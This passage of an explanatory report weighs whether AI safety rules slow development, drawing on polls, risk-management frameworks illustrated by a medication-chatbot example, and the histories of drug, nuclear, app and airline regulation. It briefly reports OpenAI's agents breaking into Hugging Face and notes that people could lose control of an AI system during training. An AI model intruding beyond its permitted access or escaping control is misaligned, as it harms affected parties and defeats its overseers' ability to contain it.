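|---|---|---|
| The other player holds back | 9 − 20p | 0 |
| The other player builds | −1 − 10p | −10 |

If p is below 0.45, building is always the better choice, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If p is between 0.45 and 0.9, each player does best by copying the other, so both can safely hold back if they trust each other. Above 0.9, nobody should build. Grace made up the payoffs and worked through only a few cases, including p = 0.5, so the thresholds are not estimates for real AI. But the game shows that two people can agree completely about China's intentions and still disagree about whether to race, because one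 of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

By September, some advocates wanted laboratories to pace their development. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI safety called for an immediate "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", under which laboratories would work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems. Critics could reply that these legislators had settled for milder laws and were soon asking for a slowdown. They may have wanted one all along, or the summer's incidents may have changed their minds. Zvi wrote that before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing laboratories to slow down. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe problems.

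### The "false choice" argument

Many supporters of regulation think the choice between safety and innovation is a false one. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues this in detail in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She writes mostly about privacy, competition and online content. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasted her argument with Vance's claim in Paris that strict rules had made Europe late to the AI race.

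Europe has strict digital rules and few large technology companies. According to figures Bradford cites, European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, while American companies account for 73 percent. She attributes the gap mainly to causes other than regulation: Europe's digital market is still fragmented, its capital markets provide too little money to growing companies, its bankruptcy laws punish failure, and it does too little to attract skilled immigrants.

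Bradford also argues that regulation can redirect innovation. According to the Porter hypothesis, a strict rule can push companies to redesign their products, and the gains from the new design can exceed the cost of compliance. One of her examples is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply, while the share price of Meta, which depended on tracking, fell 26 percent after Meta disclosed what the change would cost. But Bradford acknowledges that Apple's privacy practices were partly a business strategy, which makes the example weak evidence about the effects of law.

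Bradford also reports evidence against her own position. By May 2018 the 500 largest American companies had reportedly spent about $7.8 billion on complying with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. A 2022 study found that many apps left Google's app store after the law took effect, and concluded that the privacy benefits came with a substantial loss of innovation. Bradford questions whether every lost app was a real innovation, but accepts that small companies bear relatively higher costs.

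This evidence doesn't refute her main claim, which is only that a country can have both strict rules and a strong technology industry. The rules could still slow development. A country with excellent capital markets could lead the world in AI and still lose three months to a safety review. Privacy and competition laws are also an imperfect guide to the effects of rules about testing frontier models.

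Herbosch analyzes the law and does not measure the speed of AI development. He compares the European AI Act with the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States, and finds that both would fail by their own standards. The AI Act's broad requirements may restrict development more than existing law does. The American ban would have left courts in different states to apply older liability and discrimination law to AI inconsistently, so companies would still have faced legal uncertainty. Herbosch therefore prefers record-keeping and similar duties. For their cost he cites a study that the European Commission published in 2021, three years before the AI Act became law, so the figures are forecasts. At most he shows that legislators can avoid much of the conflict between safety and innovation by choosing rules well, though by his account the AI Act did not avoid it.

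In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, made a similar case in 2025 when he reintroduced a bill to create a national AI authority. He argued that right-sized regulation helps innovation. Much of his evidence concerned people already dealing with unregulated AI, such as jobseekers and benefit claimants. Their troubles are a reason to have rules, but they aren't evidence about whether the rules would cause delays.

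### Slowing without aiming to

Grace counts some safety requirements as ways of slowing down. Her definition of "slowing down dangerous AI" includes reducing the speed of progress in general, moving effort away from riskier work, and halting a category of work until people are confident it is safe. She notes that requiring safety before a specific development "implies slower progress", even if slowness is not the aim.

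Requiring developers to finish safeguards before releasing a model delays the release only if the safeguards take longer than the rest of the work. Suppose a developer builds safeguards alongside each model, and they are usually ready in time but run ten weeks late for one model in five. The average delay is then two weeks per model. Someone who expects safeguards to be quick can support the requirement without wanting any delay, and still be wrong about how long safeguards take.

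Supporters of AI safeguards are often in the same position as parents who ask for a lower speed limit outside a school. The parents want their children to be safe and have nothing against cars, but drivers will still arrive a little later. If supporters of safeguards expect some delay and think it worthwhile, it is misleading for them to call the choice between safety and speed a "false choice".

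Grace's essay also suggests that people worried about AI had not always wanted slowness for its own sake. In December 2022, before the 2023 letter, she complained that those who feared human extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. They worried that less careful developers would win the race, or that they would alienate friends who worked on AI. Some hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, and others disliked seeming to side with Luddites. Grace was describing her own circle, and she noticed people discussing some forms of slowing under other names. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "a strong 'probably'".

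### What the public would accept

Polls can show whether people who like AI safety rules would still want them if the rules slowed development, but only if the question mentions the slowdown. Gallup asked such a question in a survey of more than 3,000 American adults in April and May 2025. Given a choice of two policies, 80 percent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Nine percent said it should develop those capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules.

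The result suggests that most Americans would accept some delay, but the question did not specify how much. A person who would wait a month for safer AI might refuse to wait ten years. The question also mentioned data security, which probably drew support from people who worry more about their bank details than about dangerous models. The survey was also conducted before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

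The Future of Life Institute released its own poll of Americans with the superintelligence statement. Hardin reported that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, including anyone undecided. PauseAI cites polls that put American support for a pause at 64 to 69 percent. Gallup's result deserves more weight because both organisations campaign for the policies these figures support and give the percentages without the questions.

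### Where the criticism is right

The criticism is true of PauseAI and of individuals such as Lifland and Gao who want AI development to slow down. It has also been true of Amodei since September 2026, although he wants pacing and rejects a pause. It fits the 2023 letter for models beyond GPT-4. It also fits the superintelligence statement, despite the institute's denials, though many of the statement's signers want faster progress on specialised tools.

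The "go slow" criticism is wrong about people like Ball, who want a plan for slowing down but have not decided that anyone should use it. It is also wrong about the aims of Bradford, Herbosch and Holmes, even if some rules they support would delay a product. There is little support even in PauseAI's proposal for the harsher accusation that safety advocates want slowness for its own sake. The proposal exempts narrow AI and would let training resume once people knew how to do it safely.

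## How does risk management control a known risk while work goes on?

Risk management means repeatedly finding hazards, estimating their risk, comparing that risk with a limit, reducing it and checking the result. Airlines, banks and nuclear power stations use some version of this process, and the reply to the "go slow" criticism depends on it.

The most general guide is *Risk management* (2018), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for any organisation and any kind of risk. It is only advice, and ISO does not offer it as a basis for certification. The standard claims that risk management "encourages innovation" but gives no evidence.

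NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) applies similar ideas to AI. The framework is voluntary, and NIST, the American government's standards institute, is now revising it. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, and "map" means working out where people will use a system and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those problems, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them.

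*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contains a more detailed plan for frontier models. Developers publish their own frontier safety frameworks, describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Campos and colleagues objected that these frameworks lacked a well-defined limit on risk, and warned that without one, risk could keep rising as models improved.

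### The steps

A hypothetical example with made-up figures shows how the steps fit together. A company plans a chatbot that will answer 2 million questions a month about medicines.

The company first sets its risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept, at 0.2 people harmed a month, or one person every five months. ISO advises organisations to set such criteria at the start. This matters because a company that waits for its test results can pick a limit that its product already meets. ISO also lets organisations amend the criteria later, which is sensible when circumstances change. But a company could also loosen its limit just to meet a deadline, so the company should record who changed the limit and why.

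Next the company looks for hazards, meaning things that could cause harm. The chatbot might give the wrong dose, miss a dangerous combination of drugs or tell someone to stop a treatment suddenly. The medical literature will describe many such errors. Campos and colleagues recommend finding others through open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. In their example, the developer of a model that can read very long documents might check what it learned about biology during training but overlook what it could learn from papers that a user pastes in.

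For each hazard, the company writes a risk model, which describes the steps that lead from the system to the harm. In this case, someone asks a question, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, and the person acts on it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use event trees to trace a fault forward to its possible consequences and fault trees to trace an accident back to its possible causes.

Putting a number on each step gives an estimate. If 1 answer in 50,000 is dangerous, the chatbot gives 40 dangerous answers a month. If people act on 5 percent of those, and everyone who does so comes to harm, the chatbot harms 2 people a month:

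2,000,000 × 1/50,000 × 0.05 = 2.

Rare failures take a lot of testing to measure. Pharmacists would have to check about 150,000 typical answers and find none dangerous to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 50,000 answers are dangerous. The share of people who act on a dangerous answer is even harder to measure, because it depends on what they do at home. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

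The estimate is ten times the tolerance, so the company has to act, and ISO lists several options. The company could avoid the risk by dropping the product, or remove its source by refusing questions about doses. It could make harm less likely by checking answers, or less severe by telling people which symptoms need a doctor. It could also share the cost through insurance, although that would not prevent anyone from taking the wrong dose. If a risk is small enough, a company can knowingly accept it.

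The company decides to check the answers. A filter stops 80 percent of the dangerous ones, which cuts the harm to 0.4 people a month, still twice the tolerance. A second check, which compares each answer with a drug database, stops 75 percent of the dangerous answers that get past the filter. This leaves a residual risk of 0.1 people a month, half the tolerance. (Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.)

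The result depends on the database check catching dangerous answers that the filter misses. If it catches none of them, the figure stays at 0.4. Testing the two checks separately would not reveal this. Of the 40 dangerous answers, the filter might stop 32 and the database check 30, or 75 percent, but all 30 could be among the 32 that the filter stopped. This could happen if both checks relied on the same out-of-date list of drug interactions. The company therefore has to test the database check on answers that have got past the filter.

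ISO points out that safeguards can also create new risks. If the filter wrongly blocked 1 percent of safe answers, about 20,000 questions a month would go unanswered, and some of the people asking might guess a dose. The company would have to count that harm too.

Someone also has to be responsible for keeping the risk within the limit. Campos and colleagues want each risk to have an owner, a senior manager who decides how to handle it. A chief risk officer challenges those decisions but does not make them, the board oversees the managers, and independent auditors check that the process works. A manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to believe a favourable test, so it helps if someone without that deadline also reviews the result. The company keeps a risk register, which lists every risk with its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and the plan for reducing it.

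After release, the company keeps measuring and repeats the earlier steps, since the figures will change. The company may update the model, or doctors may start prescribing a new drug. Even if the software stays the same, users may come to trust the chatbot more and act on 10 percent of its dangerous answers instead of 5 percent. That would double the residual risk to 0.2 people a month, the most the company has agreed to accept.

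### Indicators that trigger safeguards

The company cannot run the chatbot safely by counting injured people alone. Even if injuries occurred at the maximum rate it tolerates, it would expect only one every five months, so a fault could go on for a year before anyone saw a pattern. The company also needs something it can measure more often.

Campos and colleagues propose two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measured sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting successful attempts to get round them. Developers set the thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the matching one. This is an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky described, tied to an explicit limit on risk.

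For the chatbot, the risk indicator could be the number of questions a month, N. The control indicator could be the share of dangerous answers that the two checks stop between them, s. The company can measure s every week by feeding the checks a set of answers that pharmacists know to be dangerous. The expected number of people harmed each month is

N × 1/50,000 × 0.05 × (1 − s).

To keep this at or below 0.2, the checks must stop at least 1 − 200,000/N of the dangerous answers:

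| Questions a month | People harmed a month without checks | Share of dangerous answers the checks must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.2 | None |
| 1 million | 1 | 80% |
| 2 million | 2 | 90% |
| 4 million | 4 | 95% |
| 8 million | 8 | 97.5% |

At 2 million questions a month, the checks must stop 90 percent of dangerous answers. They stop 95 percent if they work as planned, but only 80 percent if the database check catches nothing that the filter misses. The weekly test would reveal that failure within days if the test answers resembled the chatbot's real mistakes.

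The tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. A company with a fixed tolerance and weak safeguards has to limit the danger itself, which for the chatbot means capping the number of questions. Campos and colleagues thought frontier developers were often in this position, because they had few safeguards against the most serious risks and could mainly adjust how capable their models were. If a developer cannot reach the required control threshold, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development until it can.

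Their own example, also hypothetical, concerns cyberattacks. If a model solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity problems, its developer must reach a specified level of security, with the aim of keeping the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. Simple multiplication can't convert a benchmark score into dollars of damage, so they suggest surveying experts. For example, experts could estimate which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. They concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance.

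Control indicators can cover containment measures, which limit who can access a model or what an AI agent can reach, and deployment measures, which limit what users can do with the model. For a model already capable of serious harm, Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that it will not cause such harm. They wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a way to provide strong evidence of this kind for large language models.

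Developers' first thresholds were much vaguer than these. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as Karnofsky described it, tested for AI that could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. A threshold stated in words can still trigger a safeguard, but it gives a developer in a hurry more room to argue that its model hasn't crossed it.

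### What saves time

How much this process delays a project depends largely on when the company does the work and how much effort it spends on small risks. NIST recommends the most thorough process for the highest risks, and warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources. The OCC (2026), an American banking regulator, takes a similar approach. Its framework for examining how banks use AI includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into tiers by risk. A tool that tidies up meeting notes needs less testing than one that decides who gets a loan.

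Most safety work can also be done without delaying the project. Campos and colleagues propose that developers set the risk tolerance, write the risk models, choose the thresholds and prepare the safeguards before the final training run begins. They add that teams face less commercial pressure to cut corners when they do this work early than when they do it just before a launch.

Suppose the chatbot takes 180 days to develop and the safety work takes 90. If the company starts the safety work only when the chatbot is finished, the project takes 270 days, 50 percent longer. But it can write the risk model, build the filter and collect test answers while other staff develop the chatbot. If only a 9-day final test has to wait for the finished product, the project takes 189 days, a delay of 5 percent. These figures are invented too, and they hold only if the safety team does not take engineers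 or computers from the main project. Developers' real delays may be quite different.

Tests during training can prevent a long wait at the end. Campos and colleagues recommend repeating them at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. Developers can also forecast when a model will reach a threshold by using scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's size or computing power and its performance. If a model is forecast to reach the hacking threshold in three months, and the required security takes two months to build, the developer can finish the security in time. A developer that discovers the problem only in the final test has to wait two months. The forecast may be wrong, so the tests have to continue.

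A staged release lets a company start before all its safeguards are finished. With the filter alone, the chatbot could answer 1 million questions a month within the tolerance, so the company could launch at that size, finish the database check and then open the service to everyone. However, early users would face four times as much risk per question as users of the finished service. The staged launch stays within the tolerance because the company set it as a monthly total, and a limit on the risk per question might have ruled the launch out.

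It also helps if the company can quickly undo a release. NIST wants organisations to have a way to override or switch off a system that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and to decide beforehand who will do it. Suppose a faulty update disables both of the chatbot's checks, and the harm returns to 2 people a month. The expected harm from the fault is about 0.07 people if the company restores the old version within a day, and 2 if it takes a month. A company that can reverse an update this quickly can justify releasing it with less testing than one that can't. This doesn't work for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot take it back.

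Incident reports let other developers fix a fault before it affects their own systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, collecting evidence and shutting down whatever the agent should not be doing. Developers should then tell the affected parties and the government, and share information with the public. They should also verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. This can cause a real delay, but the condition for restarting concerns the agent's containment and does not require the developer to stop its other projects.

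Responsibility for such incidents is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, and lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of "AI", as Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*.) A hospital that offered the medication chatbot to its patients, for example, might be the first to hear of an injury, but only the developer could repair the model.

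### Who sets the tolerance?

ISO leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, and advises it to consider its values, its obligations and the views of the people affected. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance either, but tells organisations to follow existing rules where there are any and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be usable where nobody has worked out how to set one.

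Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as happens in other dangerous industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, wants catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. As AI had no such regulator when they wrote, they asked developers to publish their own tolerances after consulting the public. Developers were already setting tolerances without saying so, since releasing a product means accepting the risk that remains after its safeguards. If the medication company had launched at full size with only the filter, it would have accepted 0.4 injuries a month even if nobody had calculated the number.

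Choosing a tolerance is a value judgment. Testing can show that one design will harm 0.4 people a month and another 0.1, but not how many injuries are acceptable in exchange for 2 million answers. Two people who agree on every figure could still disagree about how many are acceptable. One might point out that many users have no other source of advice and would suffer more harm without the chatbot. The other might reply that the company collects the revenue while the patients bear the injuries, and that most patients never agreed to the risk.

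Comparing the chatbot with pharmacists would help, but NIST notes that such comparisons are hard to make systematically because AI systems do different tasks from people, and do them differently. Even a perfect comparison would not settle how safe the chatbot should be. Some people would accept one that makes as many dangerous mistakes as a pharmacist, while others would want far fewer mistakes because a fault in one model can affect millions of people at once.

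The choice of unit is also a value judgment. A limit on the total number of injuries becomes stricter for each user as a service grows. A limit on injuries per question gives every user the same protection but allows total injuries to rise with use. The aviation standard works the same way, so it permits more accidents as people fly more.

The three guides differ on what to do when a risk is above the tolerance and nobody can reduce it. ISO offers dropping the activity as one option, but also says that an organisation with no adequate treatment should record the risk and keep it under review. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one, NIST wants development and deployment to "cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk. Campos and colleagues would also stop development. A company could therefore follow the ISO standard and carry on where NIST would want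 it to stop.

### What the process assumes

This process suits the medication chatbot because its main risk is known. People disagree about whether the gravest risks of AI are also known well enough to be managed this way.

Controlling a risk while work goes on requires someone who can describe the hazard. The company could build its filter because it knew what a dangerous answer about medicines looked like. Red teaming can find hazards that nobody had listed, but a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. NIST asks organisations to have procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once they have identified it, which helps only if they identify it before it does serious damage.

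The estimate must be accurate enough to support a decision. If the chatbot's residual risk of 0.1 were wrong by a factor of two, the true figure would be between 0.05 and 0.2, still within the company's tolerance. If it were wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, and the company could not tell whether the chatbot was safe enough to release. NIST warns that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low.

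Estimates are especially hard to make for systems that do not exist yet, such as the AI in Karnofsky's example that helps someone make a biological weapon. Methods for measuring that kind of help are still in draft. On 24 November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and asked for public comments on how to evaluate "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what a person can do. In August, it had published a draft method for organisations to design their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

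The company must also be able to test its safeguards. It can feed the filter thousands of dangerous answers without hurting anyone, and the chatbot's mistakes don't adapt to get past it. A safeguard against hackers is harder to test, because hackers look for its weaknesses and try something else when they fail. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to put as much effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. Testers with less time or skill than the attackers will make the model look safer than it is.

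Finally, there must be time to react. The chatbot harms people one at a time, so the company can notice a fault and correct it while the damage is still small. Monitoring is much less useful against harm that happens all at once or can't be reversed. Tests must also happen before the danger begins. An aircraft mostly endangers people once it starts flying, so its makers can do most of their checks before then. But Campos and colleagues point out that people could lose control of an AI system during training, in which case a final test before release would come too late.

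## Have safety rules slowed other technologies?

Critics of AI safety rules often cite medicines, nuclear power and mobile apps as industries that regulation held back. People who disagree cite airlines, software and driverless cars, which became safer while they grew. Both sides picked examples that suit them, so the six cases aren't a fair sample of regulated industries. Nobody can observe how an industry would have developed without a rule, so researchers compare it with something else, such as a forecast, another country or a rival app store. Many of the disputes are about whether that comparison was sound.

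### Drugs after 1962

From 1938, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments to US drug law, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It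 forecast about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he blamed the amendments for the whole fall.

Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug as they gained experience with it. Drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 14.0 percent of sales outside hospitals one year after launch and 13.6 percent after four years, while their share in hospitals doubled. He concluded that the old law had allowed little waste on useless drugs, and that the new one cost patients about $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

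This test assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, point out that a drug's benefits and risks are not obvious and that finding them takes controlled studies of many patients. Steady sales could mean that doctors kept prescribing drugs that did nothing. The FDA's later review of older medicines supports this suspicion, having judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective by 1984. However, many of those 1,051 were combinations of existing ingredients, which Peltzman's main count leaves out.

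Peltzman also treated everything his equation could not explain as an effect of the amendments. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed other possible causes. Scientists might already have made the easier discoveries, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and better laboratory methods might have led companies to do more testing anyway. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, a drop that Peltzman attributed to market conditions.

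Grabowski and colleagues used Britain for comparison because it had a strong drug industry but did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the threefold fall reflects causes that both countries shared, American rules account for the remaining factor of two. In a fuller analysis, they found that the amendments multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 2.3. They thought this was probably an underestimate, because British companies developing drugs for the American market also had to meet its rules.

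This is good evidence that the 1962 law slowed drug development, though probably by less than Peltzman thought. It is weaker evidence against safety reviews, because the FDA was already reviewing drugs for safety in the 1950s, when companies introduced about 40 new ones a year. The FDA also kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. Peltzman's study leaves out any effect of the 1962 law on drug safety, so it can't show whether the law did more good than harm.

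### Faster drug reviews after 1992

By the 1980s, the FDA's reviews had become very slow. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) examined all 1,355 new drugs the agency approved from 1980 to 2022 and found that the median review took 26.6 months before late 1992.

That year Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees. In return, the agency had to review most drugs within 12 months, and later within 10, or risk losing funds (Harvard News Office, 2008). GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that new drugs reached patients sooner. The median review took 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, when another law made it easier to qualify for a fast review. Approvals rose from 23 a year before the fees to 45 a year.

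The FDA now approves more new drugs a year than companies introduced each year in the 1950s, even though companies still have to prove that each one works. But companies now spend far more on research, and the modern total includes biological medicines such as antibodies. More than half of the approvals came through programmes that didn't require a drug to address an unmet need or improve on existing treatments.

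The evidence on whether faster reviews made drugs less safe is mixed:

- Pharmaceutical Executive's *study shows faster approval does not affect safety* reported a count by Tufts University researchers. Companies or regulators had withdrawn 7 of the 217 drugs from the 1980s and 11 of the 311 from the 1990s, or about 3 percent and 4 percent.
- *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted both withdrawals and new black-box warnings, the FDA's most serious kind. There were 26.7 per 100 drugs after the 1992 law and 21.2 per 100 before it.
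- Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with others from 1993 to 2005. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 deadline drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the other 226.

Carpenter corrected these figures after the FDA found errors in his first version, and he said the agency's records had errors too. Drugs whose reviews ran until the deadline may also have been more difficult cases. Still, his result suggests that a last-minute rush may do more harm than a quick review. He and his colleagues argued, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews efficient without the added risk. GAO found signs of strain among the FDA's reviewers, including high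 turnover and missed training.

Safety problems also have to be weighed against the benefit of getting drugs sooner. Danzon and Keuffel describe a 2004 study by the economist Mary Olson, who estimated that the 1992 law led to 61 to 83 percent more fatal drug reactions, but calculated that these extra reactions cancelled only 8 percent of the years of life that patients gained from earlier access, or 11 percent if doctors had failed to report many reactions. Her result depends on another researcher's estimate of how much the new drugs lengthened lives. If it is roughly right, patients lost far more years of life to the old delays than to the faster reviews, and the critics of slow regulation had a strong case.

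Developing a drug takes about twelve years on average, and most of that time goes to research and trials rather than regulatory review. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine makers saved time by overlapping trial stages and by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The FDA then authorised Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the company applied.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants became much more expensive, which fits Andreessen's complaint about precaution. But researchers disagree about how much of the increase came from safety rules.

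The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, gave one of the highest estimates of how much regulation raised the cost of nuclear plants. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he wrote that constantly tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, after adjusting for inflation.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) used five decades of data to work out which parts of a plant had become more expensive and why. They attributed more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than to the reactor. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Later plants of a given design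 also cost more than the first, whereas in most industries costs fall with practice.

But these categories can hide the effects of regulation. If a new rule requires an inspector to check every weld, the builders wait and their supervisors work longer, so the rule's cost is recorded as supervision and low productivity. Conversely, the managers of a badly run project may blame its regulator. This is one reason nobody has produced an agreed percentage for regulation's share of costs.

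Nuclear plant costs were rising even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to many new requirements. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found costs grew by 15 to 20 percent between March 1967 and March 1968. More expensive labour and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points. The rest came from interest rates, longer schedules, changing safety requirements and money that builders set aside in case the requirements changed again.

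Comparisons with Asia haven't settled how much safety rules raised the cost of nuclear power. McMahon, in *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the west*, described an MIT study that put the cost of plants at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and above $8,000 in the West. The MIT researchers mainly blamed project design and construction management. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* disagrees, and remarks that progressive supporters of nuclear power now deny that regulation raised costs much, while opponents say that it did. Asian countries have safety regulators too, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how countries regulate.

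The timing of a safety rule probably matters a great deal. Suppose a utility has borrowed $4 billion at 8 percent interest and has nearly finished a nuclear plant when a new rule forces it to replace some pipes, which takes a year. The utility pays $320 million in extra interest on top of the cost of the pipes. If it had known about the rule before construction began, it would have paid only for better pipes. After Three Mile Island, American regulators demanded many such changes to plants already under construction.

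### Mobile apps

The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to make them, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the value people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

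The missing new apps matter most in this argument, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 becomes a hit and that luck decides which. If the law cut the number of new apps from 100,000 a year to 50,000, the number of hits would fall from 100 to 50. People would lose those 50 hits even if most of the other missing apps were worthless.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been clearing out its store at the same time. In December 2017 Google had announced that it would remove apps that did not meet newer technical standards, the first large removal in the store's ten years. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared in one day in March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no similar collapse. Apple's store lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took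 effect, but it had been losing them at a similar rate before.

Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and decided that the dates did not fit. The Oxford researchers think Janßen's team overlooked the clear-out. If so, the study greatly overstates how many apps the law drove away. The clear-out is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, although the Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter screening and new search rankings contributed. They accept that the law may have made some apps unviable. The law probably reduced innovation, but this study is not a reliable measure of how much.

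Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on privacy, which the law was meant to protect. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of their study, notes that European apps became less intrusive.

### Airlines

Flying became much safer while it became much more common. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the 1968–77 level of risk, 4.5 billion boardings would lead to almost 13,000 deaths a year, compared with about 330 at the 2018–22 level.

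Regulators have contributed by requiring manufacturers to show that a new type of aircraft meets safety standards before airlines can use it. They also license pilots and check maintenance. When an aircraft crashes, independent investigators look for the cause and recommend changes. In the United States, these investigators work for a separate agency, so they can criticise the regulator.

Airlines and regulators also learn from accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about such incidents.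 People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which encourages reporting.

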